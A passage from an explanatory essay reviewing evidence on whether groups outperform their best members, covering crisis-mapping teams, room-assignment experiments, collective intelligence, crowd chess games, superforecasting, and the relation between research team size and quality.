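To judge the maps, the researchers merged all the events that any team had reported, removed duplicates and checked the rest by hand, which left 49 events. A team's *precision* was the share of its reports that were correct, and its *recall* was the share of the 49 events that it found. Its overall score combined the two:

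*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is low if either precision or recall is low. A team that reported 40 events, 28 of them correctly, would have a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.57 and a score of 0.63. A team that reported one event correctly and nothing else would have perfect precision but score only 0.04.

Members of the largest teams put in about 30 per cent less effort than people working alone. Effort here means the number of actions each person took, weighted by how long such actions usually took. People in large teams also chose easier work. They spent roughly half as much time classifying events, which takes thought, and roughly 50 per cent more time sorting messages, which often takes only a click.

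They did this even though the researchers monitored everyone and paid each person for their own active time. The rate ranged from $6 to $15 an hour, depending on the team's result. Someone who did only easy work would lower the team's result, and so everyone's pay, but one person in a team of 32 had only a small effect.

Larger teams nevertheless scored higher, all the way up to 32 people, contrary to what Brooks's law would suggest. Each extra person seemed to add less than the one before, though the data were too noisy to establish this. Many members of the large teams complained afterwards that there had been too many people to coordinate, and wrongly believed that smaller teams would have done better.

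To test whether working together had helped, Mao and colleagues pooled the reports of people who had worked alone and compared these pools with the real teams. Small pools generally beat real teams of the same size, as we would expect if people in teams loaf. But the pools did best at about eight people and got worse as they grew larger. Real teams of 16 or more people averaged 0.535, compared with 0.348 for pools of that size.

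Large pools do badly because they keep everyone's mistakes. An event can be reported correctly in only one way but incorrectly in many, so as a pool grows, correct reports increasingly repeat each other while errors accumulate. Suppose each person makes four errors that nobody else makes, and eight people together find 36 of the 49 events while sixteen find 40. The pool of eight has 36 correct reports and 32 errors, and scores 0.62. The pool of sixteen has 40 correct reports and 64 errors, and scores 0.52. In a real team, people could correct a colleague's error or see that someone had already reported an event.

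This is good evidence that coordination can help more than it hinders in groups of more than a handful, but the comparison favors the teams somewhat. Only 18 people had worked alone, so the researchers compared teams of up to 32 with pools of at most 18. That probably mattered little, since the pools were already getting worse with size, and the best team of 16 also beat pools of the best size. A more serious problem is that nobody edited the pooled work. A manager could have people work separately and then pay one of them to check the results, or keep only the reports that two people had made independently.

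The largest teams also did about as well as the original volunteers, a group of 18 to 32 people who had worked for 12 hours with shared documents and Skype. This comparison is rough because the volunteers recorded individual messages rather than events. If it is approximately right, better software and a shared map can save a group a lot of time.

### Assigning students to rooms

Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, kept their groups at three people and varied the difficulty of the task. Participants assigned imaginary students to rooms, which each student valued differently. They tried to maximize the total value while respecting constraints, such as that two particular students could not share a room.

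An easy version of the task had six students, four rooms and two constraints, while a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 constraints. Without the constraints, there are 4,096 ways to assign the students to rooms in the easy version and about 18 quadrillion in the hard one.

The researchers first measured the skill of 1,200 people working alone. Then 196 groups of three and 234 individuals each did five new tasks, with up to ten minutes per task. Group members could chat by text and move different students at the same time. The researchers compared the groups with people who had worked alone, including those who had been the highest-scoring, fastest or most efficient of three in the earlier test.

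The answer depended on what they measured:

- **Solution quality.** Groups scored higher than an average individual, but slightly lower than the highest-scoring one.
- **Speed.** On the hardest task, groups finished as quickly as the fastest individual. They had no such advantage on easy tasks.
- **Efficiency.** This is the score divided by the time taken. Groups were less efficient than the selected individuals on easy tasks, but more efficient than even the most efficient individual on the hardest one.

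The efficiency result mostly reflects speed, so it is weaker evidence of synergy than it appears. Most scores were between 80 and 100 per cent of the maximum, while times could range from one to ten minutes. An individual who reaches 95 per cent in six minutes gains about 16 points a minute. A group that reaches 90 per cent in five minutes gains 18, so it counts as more efficient despite having the worse solution. The group's three members also use 15 minutes of labor in total, compared with the individual's six.

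The software recorded the time of every move, so the researchers could see when groups gained and lost time. Groups produced their first solution sooner than individuals, and on hard tasks they also reached their best one sooner. They then spent longer on exploration that led to nothing better, and longer agreeing to submit. This extra time was about the same on easy and hard tasks, while the benefits grew with difficulty. If this pattern held for larger groups and harder problems, it would strongly favor large organizations, but three people need little coordination to agree on a room plan.

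Groups also tried more arrangements than individuals did, at a faster rate and over a wider range, but the best arrangement they found was no better than the highest-scoring individual's. They then failed to submit their best arrangement about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for that individual. Software that saved the best solution so far would fix the failure to submit it, but getting groups to find better solutions is harder. One explanation Almaatouq and colleagues suggest is that the best individuals have a better mental picture of the problem and can reject bad moves without trying them, in which case the groups' extra searching did not make up for their worse judgement.

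### A study with the opposite result

Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together*, adapted the room task for groups who talked by video, and reported the opposite effect of difficulty. On easy tasks, groups scored 100 per cent of the maximum and individuals 94 per cent. On harder ones, groups scored 90 per cent and individuals 94 per cent. The designs differ in several ways:

| | Almaatouq and colleagues | Nederhand and colleagues |
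|---|---|---|
| Groups of three | 196 | 7 on easy tasks, 7 on harder ones |
| People working alone | 234 | 21 on easy tasks, 22 on harder ones |
| Example of a hard task | 18 students, 8 rooms, 18 constraints | 8 students, 6 rooms, 8 constraints |
| Communication | Text chat; all members could move students | Video call; one member shared their screen |
| Comparison | Average and selected individuals | Average individuals |
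| Time taken | Measured | Not measured |

The harder task in the video study was not very hard. It allowed about 1.7 million arrangements, while the hard version in the earlier study allowed roughly ten billion times as many, and people working alone scored as well on it as on the easy task. The difference between groups and individuals on the harder task narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). That figure overstates the evidence, because the analysis counted the 21 people in seven groups as 21 separate results, although each group gave a single answer.

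The two studies' results also conflict less than they seem to. In both, groups outscored average individuals on easy tasks. In the earlier study, the advantage that grew with difficulty was mainly in speed and efficiency, and Nederhand and colleagues did not measure time. The scores on harder tasks still conflict, and there the larger study deserves much more weight. But Nederhand and colleagues suggest that the person sharing the screen took the lead while the others sat back. This may be a real problem, because a group that works through one person's screen loses much of the benefit of having three people.

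### Which tasks suit groups

No single task can settle whether groups beat individuals, so Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Task Space*, gave 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, to 1,231 people working alone or in groups of three or six. Groups beat the average individual on 19 of the tasks but beat the best individual on only five. Across combinations of task, difficulty and group size, group performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60 per cent better.

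In one task, assigning students to rooms, groups again had a larger advantage over average individuals when the task was harder. But in Whac-a-Mole, a game of hitting targets as they pop up, their advantage was smaller when the game was harder. Greater difficulty therefore does not always increase groups' advantage, and may do so only when it gives people more work to share.

Hu and colleagues described each task by 24 features, such as whether it divides into useful parts and whether people can verify an answer. They used these features and the results on 15 tasks to predict the results on the other five, and their predictions were better than those from a traditional classification. That classification puts both making words from letters and writing advertisements under "generating ideas", but of the two, groups beat their best member only at making words. Knowledge at Wharton's *When do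 teams outperform individuals* reports Hu's explanation that everyone can quickly see that a word is valid, while people can argue indefinitely about a slogan.

If this is right, groups should do better in mathematics, where people can check a proof, than in strategy, where they may not learn for years whether a plan was good. Crowd chess and teams of forecasters are closer tests of strategy. The verifiable tasks in these experiments were also ones where somebody could find the answer quickly, which isn't true of every verifiable problem. Mathematicians could check proposed proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, but they took more than three centuries to find a correct one.

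### A general intelligence of groups?

Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence requires general ability, so it matters whether groups have something like the general intelligence of individuals. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Because of these correlations, a statistical method called factor analysis can give each person a single score that usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in test results.

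In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues applied the same method to groups. As *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* explains, they gave groups tasks that called for different kinds of collaboration and found that one factor, which they called *collective intelligence*, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in performance.

*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* summarizes a study by Woolley and colleagues of 192 groups of three to five people. The groups' collective intelligence factor had a correlation of 0.52 with how well they did at computerized checkers and 0.28 with how well they did at architectural design. Its correlation with the members' average intelligence was only 0.15, so average intelligence accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in the factor (the square of the correlation).

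Groups did better when members took turns speaking more equally and scored well on a test of reading emotions from pictures of eyes. Groups with more women also did better, because women tended to score higher on that test. If these results are right, an organization might improve its groups a good deal without hiring smarter people.

Critics question how large the factor's effect is and whether it is independent of members' own ability. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of only 0.26 between the factor and performance on other tasks, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. Most of the studies did not control for members' own intelligence, so some of that 7 per cent may come from having clever members. *High-performing teams* quotes an estimate by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta that individual IQ explains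 about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, about forty times the share in Woolley's study. The eye test may also distinguish poorly between people, because so many score near the top.

Woolley and several colleagues defended the idea with a larger analysis. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How a group collaborated predicted the factor best, followed by members' individual skill and then the group's composition. Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers worked, described collaboration as about twice as important as skill. That does not prove that better collaboration causes better results, because able people may also find it easier to work together. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and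 Woolley, 2025), a later analysis of the same number of groups, favored a more complicated model with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, arranged in a hierarchy.

The room experiment measured each person's skill at the same kind of task before putting them into groups. *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2023) found that members' average skill predicted a group's results better than social perceptiveness, diversity of skill and diversity of thinking style combined. In groups that talked more, the extra time outweighed the gain in solution quality, though groups that took turns were considerably faster.

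General intelligence tests might predict much less than this, because a clever person can still be bad at assigning rooms. The importance of skill therefore depends partly on how researchers measure it, and nobody has a single figure that covers all tasks. Members' ability seems to matter a great deal when it is ability at the task in question, as it usually is in research.

Even a well-established group factor would not show that groups can outdo individuals, because it compares groups with each other, much as an IQ test compares people. The highest-scoring group might still do worse than its best member.

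### From an hour's work to a research institute

The largest team in any of these experiments had 32 members, or 496 pairs of people. An organization of a thousand has about a thousand times as many pairs, and nobody has run a randomized experiment on one that large. In the typhoon study, scores rose steadily as teams grew from 1 to 32 people, but the rise could continue well beyond that or stop at 50.

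The teams were also new. Most consisted of strangers who worked together for an hour or less, with only a short tutorial as training. Experienced teams would probably do better. The Standby Task Force began as a single group of volunteers and only later developed specialist teams for finding, locating and checking reports. But new teams on simple tasks also avoid some of the worst difficulties of research, such as spending years learning a field, explaining it to colleagues from other fields, and losing experts to retirement partway through a project.

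The tasks are the main obstacle to drawing conclusions about deep research. Every participant could understand the room problem in full, and a computer could find the best solution. The typhoon messages were easy to divide among any number of readers. None of these tasks required an idea that nobody had had before, so they cannot settle whether some problems can be solved only if one person understands the whole problem. A proper test would need enough unsolved problems, and enough teams that stayed together for years, to compare groups with individuals.

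## Whether a group can out-think its best strategist

Strategy is hard to study in a laboratory, but board games are a close substitute, because a plan in chess or Go succeeds or fails within hours or weeks. In an Arbital entry, Yudkowsky uses Go as an example of a task at which he thinks corporations are not superhuman. He imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010. It could pick its strongest player, but he thinks it would not play far above that person's level, and so would lose to the world champion. Boeing, by contrast, can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could.

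Engineers can design an aircraft's wings and landing gear at the same time once they have agreed on weights and loads. A Go team could also give each member a different move to study, but the value of a move depends on everything that might follow it, and somebody has to compare the results. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often worse than their chief executive. If he is right, groups rarely achieve strong synergy (beating their best member) in strategy.

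In May 2017, five leading Chinese Go professionals tried something like his thought experiment. They played as a team against DeepMind's program AlphaGo, discussing their moves, and lost. It was only one game, and the team may well have been stronger than any of its members but still much weaker than AlphaGo.

### Two kinds of efficiency

Yudkowsky thinks corporations fall furthest short on epistemic efficiency (nobody can predict an agent's errors) and instrumental efficiency (nobody can see a better plan than the one the agent follows). Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* illustrates epistemic efficiency with an estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence would not know the exact number, but if people could tell that its estimate was 10 per cent too high, it could have followed the same reasoning and corrected the estimate itself.

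The closest familiar case is the price of a heavily traded share. Prices are often wrong, sometimes badly, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which shares will rise 10 per cent in the next month. Anyone who could would buy those shares, pushing up the price until the error was gone.

A modern chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player. If it makes a move that looks like a mistake to that player, the player has probably missed something. It isn't quite efficient relative to a grandmaster with hours to think, who may occasionally find a better move.

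Share prices combine traders' estimates of what a company is worth, but no market similarly combines people's ideas into a plan. Arbital points out that nobody could spend a hundred million dollars making a market attractive to traders and get back a nuclear power plant design that no engineer could improve on.

A critic in the comments under the entry objects that very little depends on efficiency, because an agent can be enormously useful or dangerous while being better than people in some ways and worse in others. The objection also applies to substitution, since an organization could win a war with a plan that someone else could have improved. The plan only has to be good enough for the opponent the organization faces, though the worst opponent it could face is one that is efficient relative to it.

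### Four games against the crowd

Chess players have roughly tested Yudkowsky's claim several times by letting a crowd vote on each move against one strong player. In the first such game to attract much attention, in 1996, the former world champion Anatoly Karpov easily beat a crowd voting over the internet.

When Garry Kasparov played "the World" in 1999, Microsoft, the host, gave the crowd some help. Four young players, aged 14 to 19, recommended moves and explained them, and everyone could discuss the position on a forum. Each pair of moves took two days. Over 50,000 people took part, and the World played the move with the most votes, even if most people had voted for other moves.

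Kasparov won in 62 moves, but he said he had never put as much effort into any other game. The crowd owed much of its strength to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser who kept a tree of possible continuations and added the forum's suggestions and refutations to it. This saved people from repeating each other's analysis and gave voters a detailed argument for each move she recommended. Much stronger players began sending her their ideas, including Alexander Khalifman, who won a version of the world championship that summer. From the 10th move to the 50th, the crowd chose her recommendation every time, sometimes against the advice of the other three advisers.

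*Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (The Week in Chess, 2025) blames the defeat on the voting system, because the voters ignored the key players' best advice at a critical moment. Later analysis suggests they ignored it only because they trusted the adviser with the best record. Computers have since solved all positions with seven pieces, and the solutions show that the crowd still had a draw until its 54th move. One adviser, Étienne Bacrot, recommended a queen move that would have saved the game. Krush recommended giving up a pawn, which lost by force, and the crowd followed her as it usually had. Four moves later, an email mix-up delayed Krush's recommendation and the crowd chose a different move, but the position was already lost.

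Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, won much more easily in 2024. *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game* (Green) reports that he had decided to learn from Kasparov's experience and beat 68,969 people in 24 moves. Four well-known coaches provided the crowd with analysis and commentary, according to *Chess.com Community And Viswanathan Anand Breaks Record In The Largest Chess Game* (Pinhata).

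In April 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, played against the crowd. Chess.com, which hosted the game, predicted in *Announcing* (2025) that he would "almost definitely" win by a wide margin. The crowd had 24 hours to vote on each move and five coaches, one of them a grandmaster. *Announcing Your Coaches For Magnus Carlsen Vs. The World* promised that the coaches would give regular guidance, which made the setup more like the Kasparov game than the Anand one. The players used Freestyle chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, so memorized openings were of little use to either side.

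More than 143,000 people playing together online held Magnus Carlsen to a draw in 32 moves. Before the game, he had joked that however many people joined, "the average IQ will always be 100" (Firstpost, 2025). Near the end, he called their play very sound but "not going for the most enterprising options" (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess*). He thought he had a small advantage early on, but he played a little imprecisely and never got another chance.

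The crowd nearly lost much sooner. On the fifth move, 35 per cent of voters chose a bishop move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and it fell only 700 votes short of winning. After that scare and a later disappointment, the team became better organized. Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, told TarjeiJS that participants began to identify tempting blunders in advance and to ask how Carlsen would win if nobody collapsed. This approach is sensible and may explain the crowd's cautious style, since people find it easier to agree that a move is a blunder than on which of several ambitious plans is best.

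Chess.com then matched the crowd against a weaker player, Levy Rozman, a popular teacher and international master, one title below grandmaster. In *Announcing GothamChess Vs. The World Starting September 30*, the site admitted that it had been wrong about Carlsen and declined to predict the result. Rozman checkmated the crowd of 225,054 people in 41 moves. The crowd had only two coaches this time, and *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* reports that it often overruled them. Mattson complained of "capturing fever", in which the majority voted to take pieces regardless of what the discussion had concluded. The coaches did persuade voters to choose one strong pawn move, which won by 17 votes out of thousands, but three moves later the crowd fell into a trap.

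| Year | Opponent | People in the crowd | Official advisers | Computer help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Kasparov | Over 50,000 | Four young players | Yes | Kasparov won |
| 2024 | Anand | 68,969 | Four coaches | Banned | Anand won |
| 2025 | Carlsen | Over 143,000 | Five coaches | Banned | Draw |
| 2025 | Rozman | 225,054 | Two coaches | Banned | Rozman won |

Different rules on computers make the games hard to compare. In 1999 members of the crowd used chess programs freely, though the programs of the time were of little use in the final endgame. Chess.com's *Fair Play Policy* bans them, and *Site Playing Rules* also bars voters from consulting solved endgames but allows books and databases of openings. Nobody can be sure that all 143,000 people obeyed. Even a few cheats could have swayed the vote by arguing persuasively in the comments, although the result against Rozman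 a few months later suggests that the crowd was not following an engine by then.

Computer help doesn't guarantee that a group will win. In November 2024, more than 106,000 people voted on moves against the grandmaster Hans Niemann, choosing from three suggestions each turn, according to World Chess' *Historic Chess Record at Web Summit 2024* (2024). The organizers' page, *Hans Niemann vs You* (2024), reports that he won even though the crowd had AI assistance. A top engine would have beaten him easily, so either the suggestions were weaker than a top engine's moves or the crowd chose badly among them.

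### When voting helps

A crowd that votes on its moves can play much better or much worse than its average member, contrary to what Carlsen's joke assumes. Suppose a position offers two plausible moves, and each voter independently has a 55 per cent chance of choosing the right one. If 1,001 people vote, the majority is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If the wrong move looks slightly more attractive, so that each voter has only a 45 per cent chance of being right, the majority is wrong equally often.

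Voting therefore tends to remove random mistakes but not mistakes that most voters share. This fits Carlsen's remark about sound but unenterprising play. A crowd rarely overlooks a simple threat, because somebody points it out, but most players misjudge deep moves, which therefore tend to lose the vote. Coaches can help out of proportion to their number, since persuading one voter in ten is enough to raise a move's share of the vote from 45 to 55 per cent. But they also make the votes less independent, so nearly everyone repeats the coaches' mistakes.

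A better method is to give more votes to people with better records. Taken far enough, this leaves the decisions to the best few members, which is roughly what happened to the World team under Krush. She probably played much better against Kasparov than she could have alone at 15, so the group did more than find its best member. Nobody tested whether it played better than Khalifman could have with the same amount of time.

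### How little a few games can settle

Crowds have drawn one chess game and lost two against Kasparov, Anand and Carlsen. With so few games, a crowd could be nearly as strong as a world champion, or it could be considerably weaker and have been lucky to get the draw.

The *Elo* system, which chess uses to rate players, makes this easier to see. If one player's rating is *d* points below another's, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

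1/(1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>)

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player 200 points weaker can expect about 24 per cent. Suppose the crowd was 200 points weaker than Carlsen and would have drawn 40 per cent of its games with him, won 4 per cent and lost the rest, which gives an expected score of 24 per cent. If it was exactly as strong as he was, it might have drawn 60 per cent. The draw that happened is only one and a half times as likely if the crowd was Carlsen's equal as if it was 200 points weaker, so it tells us very little about which was true.

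Averaging over the games doesn't help much, because they differed in so many ways. The crowds had different advisers with different roles, and one crowd had computers. Carlsen's crowd played Freestyle chess. The opponents also got help or information that a lone player would not have. Kasparov sometimes consulted two other strong players, and he later revealed that he had been reading the World's forum during the game. Crowd size doesn't explain the pattern, since the largest crowd lost to the weakest of the four opponents.

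Craig Clawitter, a national master who voted in the game against Carlsen, said in Michigan Public's *Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown* that the public was getting so much better at chess that it might soon start winning. Those wins would come from the members becoming better players, which is a different way to strengthen an organization from making it larger.

A fairer test would have a stable team of strong players play the same opponent perhaps fifty times under the same rules, and have each member also play that opponent alone. The test would cost far less than many scientific experiments and would show whether consultation adds 20 Elo points or 200.

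### How far above its best player would a group have to be?

Even a crowd as strong as Carlsen would be far weaker than the best chess programs. His rating was 2837 when he played the crowd. The Elo formula predicts that he would score about 1.7 per cent of the points against an engine rated 700 points higher, equivalent to three or four draws and no wins in a hundred games. A team rated 100 points above Carlsen would still score only about 3 per cent.

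These percentages are only illustrations, because engine and human ratings are not on the same scale. An Elo rating measures how a player did against others in the same pool. Engines mostly play each other, on particular hardware and at particular speeds, and they have played too few serious games against top humans to link the two pools reliably. An engine listed at 3,600 might therefore not score exactly what the formula predicts against someone rated 2,837. The gap is clearly very large, though, because engines are likely to do well against grandmasters even when the grandmasters start with an advantage.

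One way to close such a gap would be to find a better best member by searching a larger population. If ability follows a bell curve, this works slowly:

| People | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 |

If strategic ability is normally distributed, increasing a group from a thousand people to a million raises the expected ability of its best strategist by about 1.6 standard deviations, and increasing it from a million to a billion adds only about 1.2. For large *n*, the expected ability of the best of *n* people, measured in standard deviations above the mean, grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln *n*, where ln is the natural logarithm.

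Suppose chess ratings in some population follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. Going from a thousand players to a million would raise the best player's rating by about 320 points. Starting from the same thousand, a 700-point gain would require roughly 70 billion players, almost nine times the number of people now alive. Teaching everyone to play 200 points better would raise the best player's rating by 200 points without adding anyone, which is one reason to care about raising everyone's ability.

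Real populations don't follow the curve exactly, and selection works better than this when most talent is undiscovered. If only one child in a hundred learns Go seriously, a country could find many better players by teaching the others. But people already search widely for chess talent, and an organization that employs the world champion can't hire anyone better.

### The best case for groups

Groups do far better at forecasting. The main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in a tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a leader losing office or a country leaving the euro, and the organizers scored the estimates once the outcome was known.

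They used the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. (With this version of the score, a forecast of 70 per cent earns 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better.)

The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without a short course in probability. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found that training and teams each made forecasts more accurate, as did putting the top 2 per cent of forecasters, later called superforecasters, in teams together. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the course, which took about an hour, improved accuracy by roughly 10 per cent, and that teams were 23 per cent more accurate than individuals in the first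 year.

Part of the gain came from arithmetic rather than teamwork. Suppose Ana and Ben forecast two events, both of which happen. Ana gives them 90 and 50 per cent, and Ben gives them 50 and 90. Each has an average Brier score of 0.13, where lower is better. The average of their forecasts is 70 per cent for both events, which scores 0.09, so the pair beats its best member without any discussion. This depends on their being wrong about different things. Averaging guarantees only that the pooled forecast never scores worse than the forecasters' average score.

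The project improved on simple averages by giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then moving the result towards 0 or 100 per cent, whichever was nearer. The last step can help because each forecaster may have only part of the evidence. Suppose three people start at 50 per cent, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70 per cent, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who knew all three pieces would multiply the three odds together and arrive at 93 per cent. If all three people had read the same newspaper article, though, 70 per cent would be right. The average should therefore be moved further when the forecasters' information overlaps less.

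*Prediction markets* also pool forecasts, by letting traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60 per cent. A trader with good reason to think the probability is 70 per cent expects to make 10 cents on each contract, and buying them pushes the price up. Traders can thus profit by correcting the market's errors, which is why the market can come close to epistemic efficiency on the questions it covers.

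In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues randomly assigned over 2,400 people in the same tournament to prediction markets or polls. Market prices beat the simple average of the polls, but team polls beat the markets once the researchers had weighted and adjusted the forecasts. Tetlock and Gardner report that teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30 per cent. They concede that the markets might have done better with real money and more traders.

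This is strong evidence that good organization can improve judgement. The experiments were large and randomized, ran for years, and used questions whose answers nobody could look up. They don't show how far a team can surpass its best member. The top scorer among thousands is partly lucky, and organizers who want to rely on the best forecaster have to pick that person beforehand.

AI systems have been catching up with these groups. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of how well people and language models predict future events. After adjusting for question difficulty, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model had 0.101. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range of December 2025 to January 2028.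 Much stronger models have appeared since, so the superforecasters' lead may already be small or gone.

Losing that lead might matter less in forecasting than in chess. If an event has a 70 per cent chance given everything anyone could know, even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and a group that says 65 per cent has 0.2125. A superintelligence could still do better by noticing evidence the group had missed. But on questions where people already have most of the useful evidence, a good team of forecasters may be close to the best that anything could do.

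### Why plans are harder to pool than probabilities

Averaging two numerical forecasts gives another sensible forecast, but a group can't average a plan to attack on the left with a plan to defend on the right. It has to choose one plan, and if it votes on each step separately, it may end up with a mixture that nobody wanted.

In 2010, Carlsen won a game against the public. Three grandmasters each suggested a move, and the public had about a minute to vote for one of them, according to the rules in *RAW Chess Challenge*. If Carlsen offered a draw, the grandmasters would decide among themselves whether to accept it. Voting on each move risked mixing incompatible plans, because each grandmaster might have had a good plan, but the second step of one plan can be useless after the first step of another.

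Organizations can partly solve this by forecasting the results of plans. A firm could ask its forecasters how much it would earn with and without a new factory, then choose the option with the higher forecast. Arbital notes that most companies don't even try using prediction markets this way to choose among known options. They probably should, but the method has two drawbacks.

Somebody has to list the possible plans before a group can forecast their results. Ten decisions with five options each make nearly ten million plans, too many for any group to forecast. A group can forecast the few that look promising, but finding those takes most of the effort, and the group needs its best strategist to do it.

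The forecasts can also mislead. Suppose the firm builds factories only when its private sales figures are good. Forecasters who know this will expect higher earnings if it builds one, because building signals good sales, even if the factory itself adds nothing. The firm could avoid this by deciding at random in some cases, but random choices are easier to accept for the color of a website than for a factory or a war.

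Strategists also get much less feedback than forecasters. The Good Judgment Project could identify its superforecasters because they had each answered many questions with clear outcomes. A general or a chief executive makes only a few major decisions, and nobody finds out how the rejected plans would have turned out. Without enough of a track record to judge strategists by, a group doesn't know whose opinion deserves more weight.

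Forecasters can also usually agree on what counts as success, while planners often disagree about it. When Carlsen's opponents had a draw within reach, some wanted to take it and others wanted to keep playing for fun, even if they lost (ABC Australia, 2025).

A group can still make its best strategist better. Advisers can check for blunders, supply forecasts and explore more possibilities than one person has time for, as the forum did for Krush. They help least when the opponent finds something none of them has considered. On his 35th move against the World, Kasparov put his king in the corner, apparently away from the action. The move astonished everyone, including a group of Russian grandmasters who had been publishing analysis throughout the game, and the crowd had no reply ready.

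## Team size and the results of published research

Chess crowds and forecasting teams test judgement well, but they don't produce new science. Publication records cover real research on a scale no experiment could match, with author names and references for tens of millions of papers. Their major weakness is that the researchers were not assigned to teams at random.

### The rise of teams

In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi reported in *Science* that teams had come to dominate the production of knowledge. Average team size had risen across fields, and team papers tended to attract more citations than single-author papers. Teams may have grown partly because of the burden of knowledge, since researchers who specialize more narrowly need more colleagues.

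Research teams have continued to grow. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, counted papers with at least five references and at least one citation. By their figures, single authors wrote 41 per cent of these papers in the 1960s but only 13 per cent in the 2010s. Over the same period, the share written by teams of ten or more rose from about one in 850 to one in 16.

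Single-author papers are also more likely to go uncited. In a broader sample that included uncited papers, Huang and Xie found that 39 per cent of single-author papers had no citations, compared with 14.5 per cent of papers by ten or more people.

Citation counts probably exaggerate how much better the teams' work is. Ten authors can tell more colleagues about a paper than one can, and each author may cite it in later work. If every author cites it twice, a ten-author paper can collect 20 citations from its own authors. Some of the uncited solo papers are probably editorials and comments, which few people would expect to cite.

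### Quality and the size of a department

Expert assessments avoid some of these problems. *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) compares the grades that specialist panels gave British university research in 2008 with the number of researchers in each group. Kenna and Berche converted the grades into a score out of 100, giving full weight to world-leading research, three-sevenths to the next grade down and one-seventh to the grade below that. A group with 20 per cent of its research in the top grade, 50 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third would score about 46.

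Their model uses the same count of pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, that makes communication expensive, but it treats each pair as a source of better work. If each of *n* people contributes *a* alone and each pair adds *b*, the group's total strength is

*S* = *an* + *bn*(*n* − 1)/2

Quality is strength per person, or *S*/*n*, so it rises by *b*/2 with every new member. This can't continue forever, because a researcher can work closely with only so many colleagues. Above a certain size, which Kenna and Berche call the breakpoint, the group splits into subgroups and quality rises slowly or not at all.

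The breakpoint was about 25 people in physics, 13 in applied mathematics, 21 in biology and 41 in the medical sciences. Pure mathematics had no visible breakpoint, which suggests that it lies at four people or fewer. A "group" here means everyone whose work a university submitted in one field (Berche, Holovatch and colleagues, 2015, *Academic research groups*), so 25 physicists are closer to a department than to a laboratory.

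Kenna and Berche also define a *critical mass*, which is half the breakpoint. To see why it is half, suppose that quality is 20 points plus one point per member, up to 25 members, and then stays at 45.

| Growth of the department | Total strength before | Total strength after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 6 people | 125 | 156 | 31 |
| From 12 to 13 people | 384 | 429 | 45 |
| From 20 to 21 people | 800 | 861 | 61 |
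| From 40 to 41 people | 1,800 | 1,845 | 45 |

A new member adds more to a department of 20 than to one of 40, because in the department of 20 they also make their colleagues slightly better. In a department of five, they have too few colleagues for this to matter much. Once a department has about 12 people, a new member adds more than they would to a large department. Kenna and Berche therefore advise funders to favor medium-sized groups.

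For a scaled organization, the part of the curve above the breakpoint matters more. If quality levels off but doesn't fall, a physics institute of 1,000 people should do about as well per person as a department of 25, which is much better than the forty-hour calculation suggests, in which meetings eventually use up everyone's time. But this estimate extrapolates to an institute far larger than the physics departments in the study. Even within the data, the levelling off is uncertain. Kenna and Berche found no statistically significant rise above the breakpoint in physics (*p* = 0.098), but with only 42 groups they could easily have missed a modest one. In eight other cases, quality did keep rising.

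Departments may also grow because their research is good. Kenna and Berche reply that if success were the main cause of growth, quality would rise with size up to the largest departments, with no earlier breakpoint. This reply isn't decisive, because the largest departments may be large because of student numbers rather than research, which would also flatten the curve.

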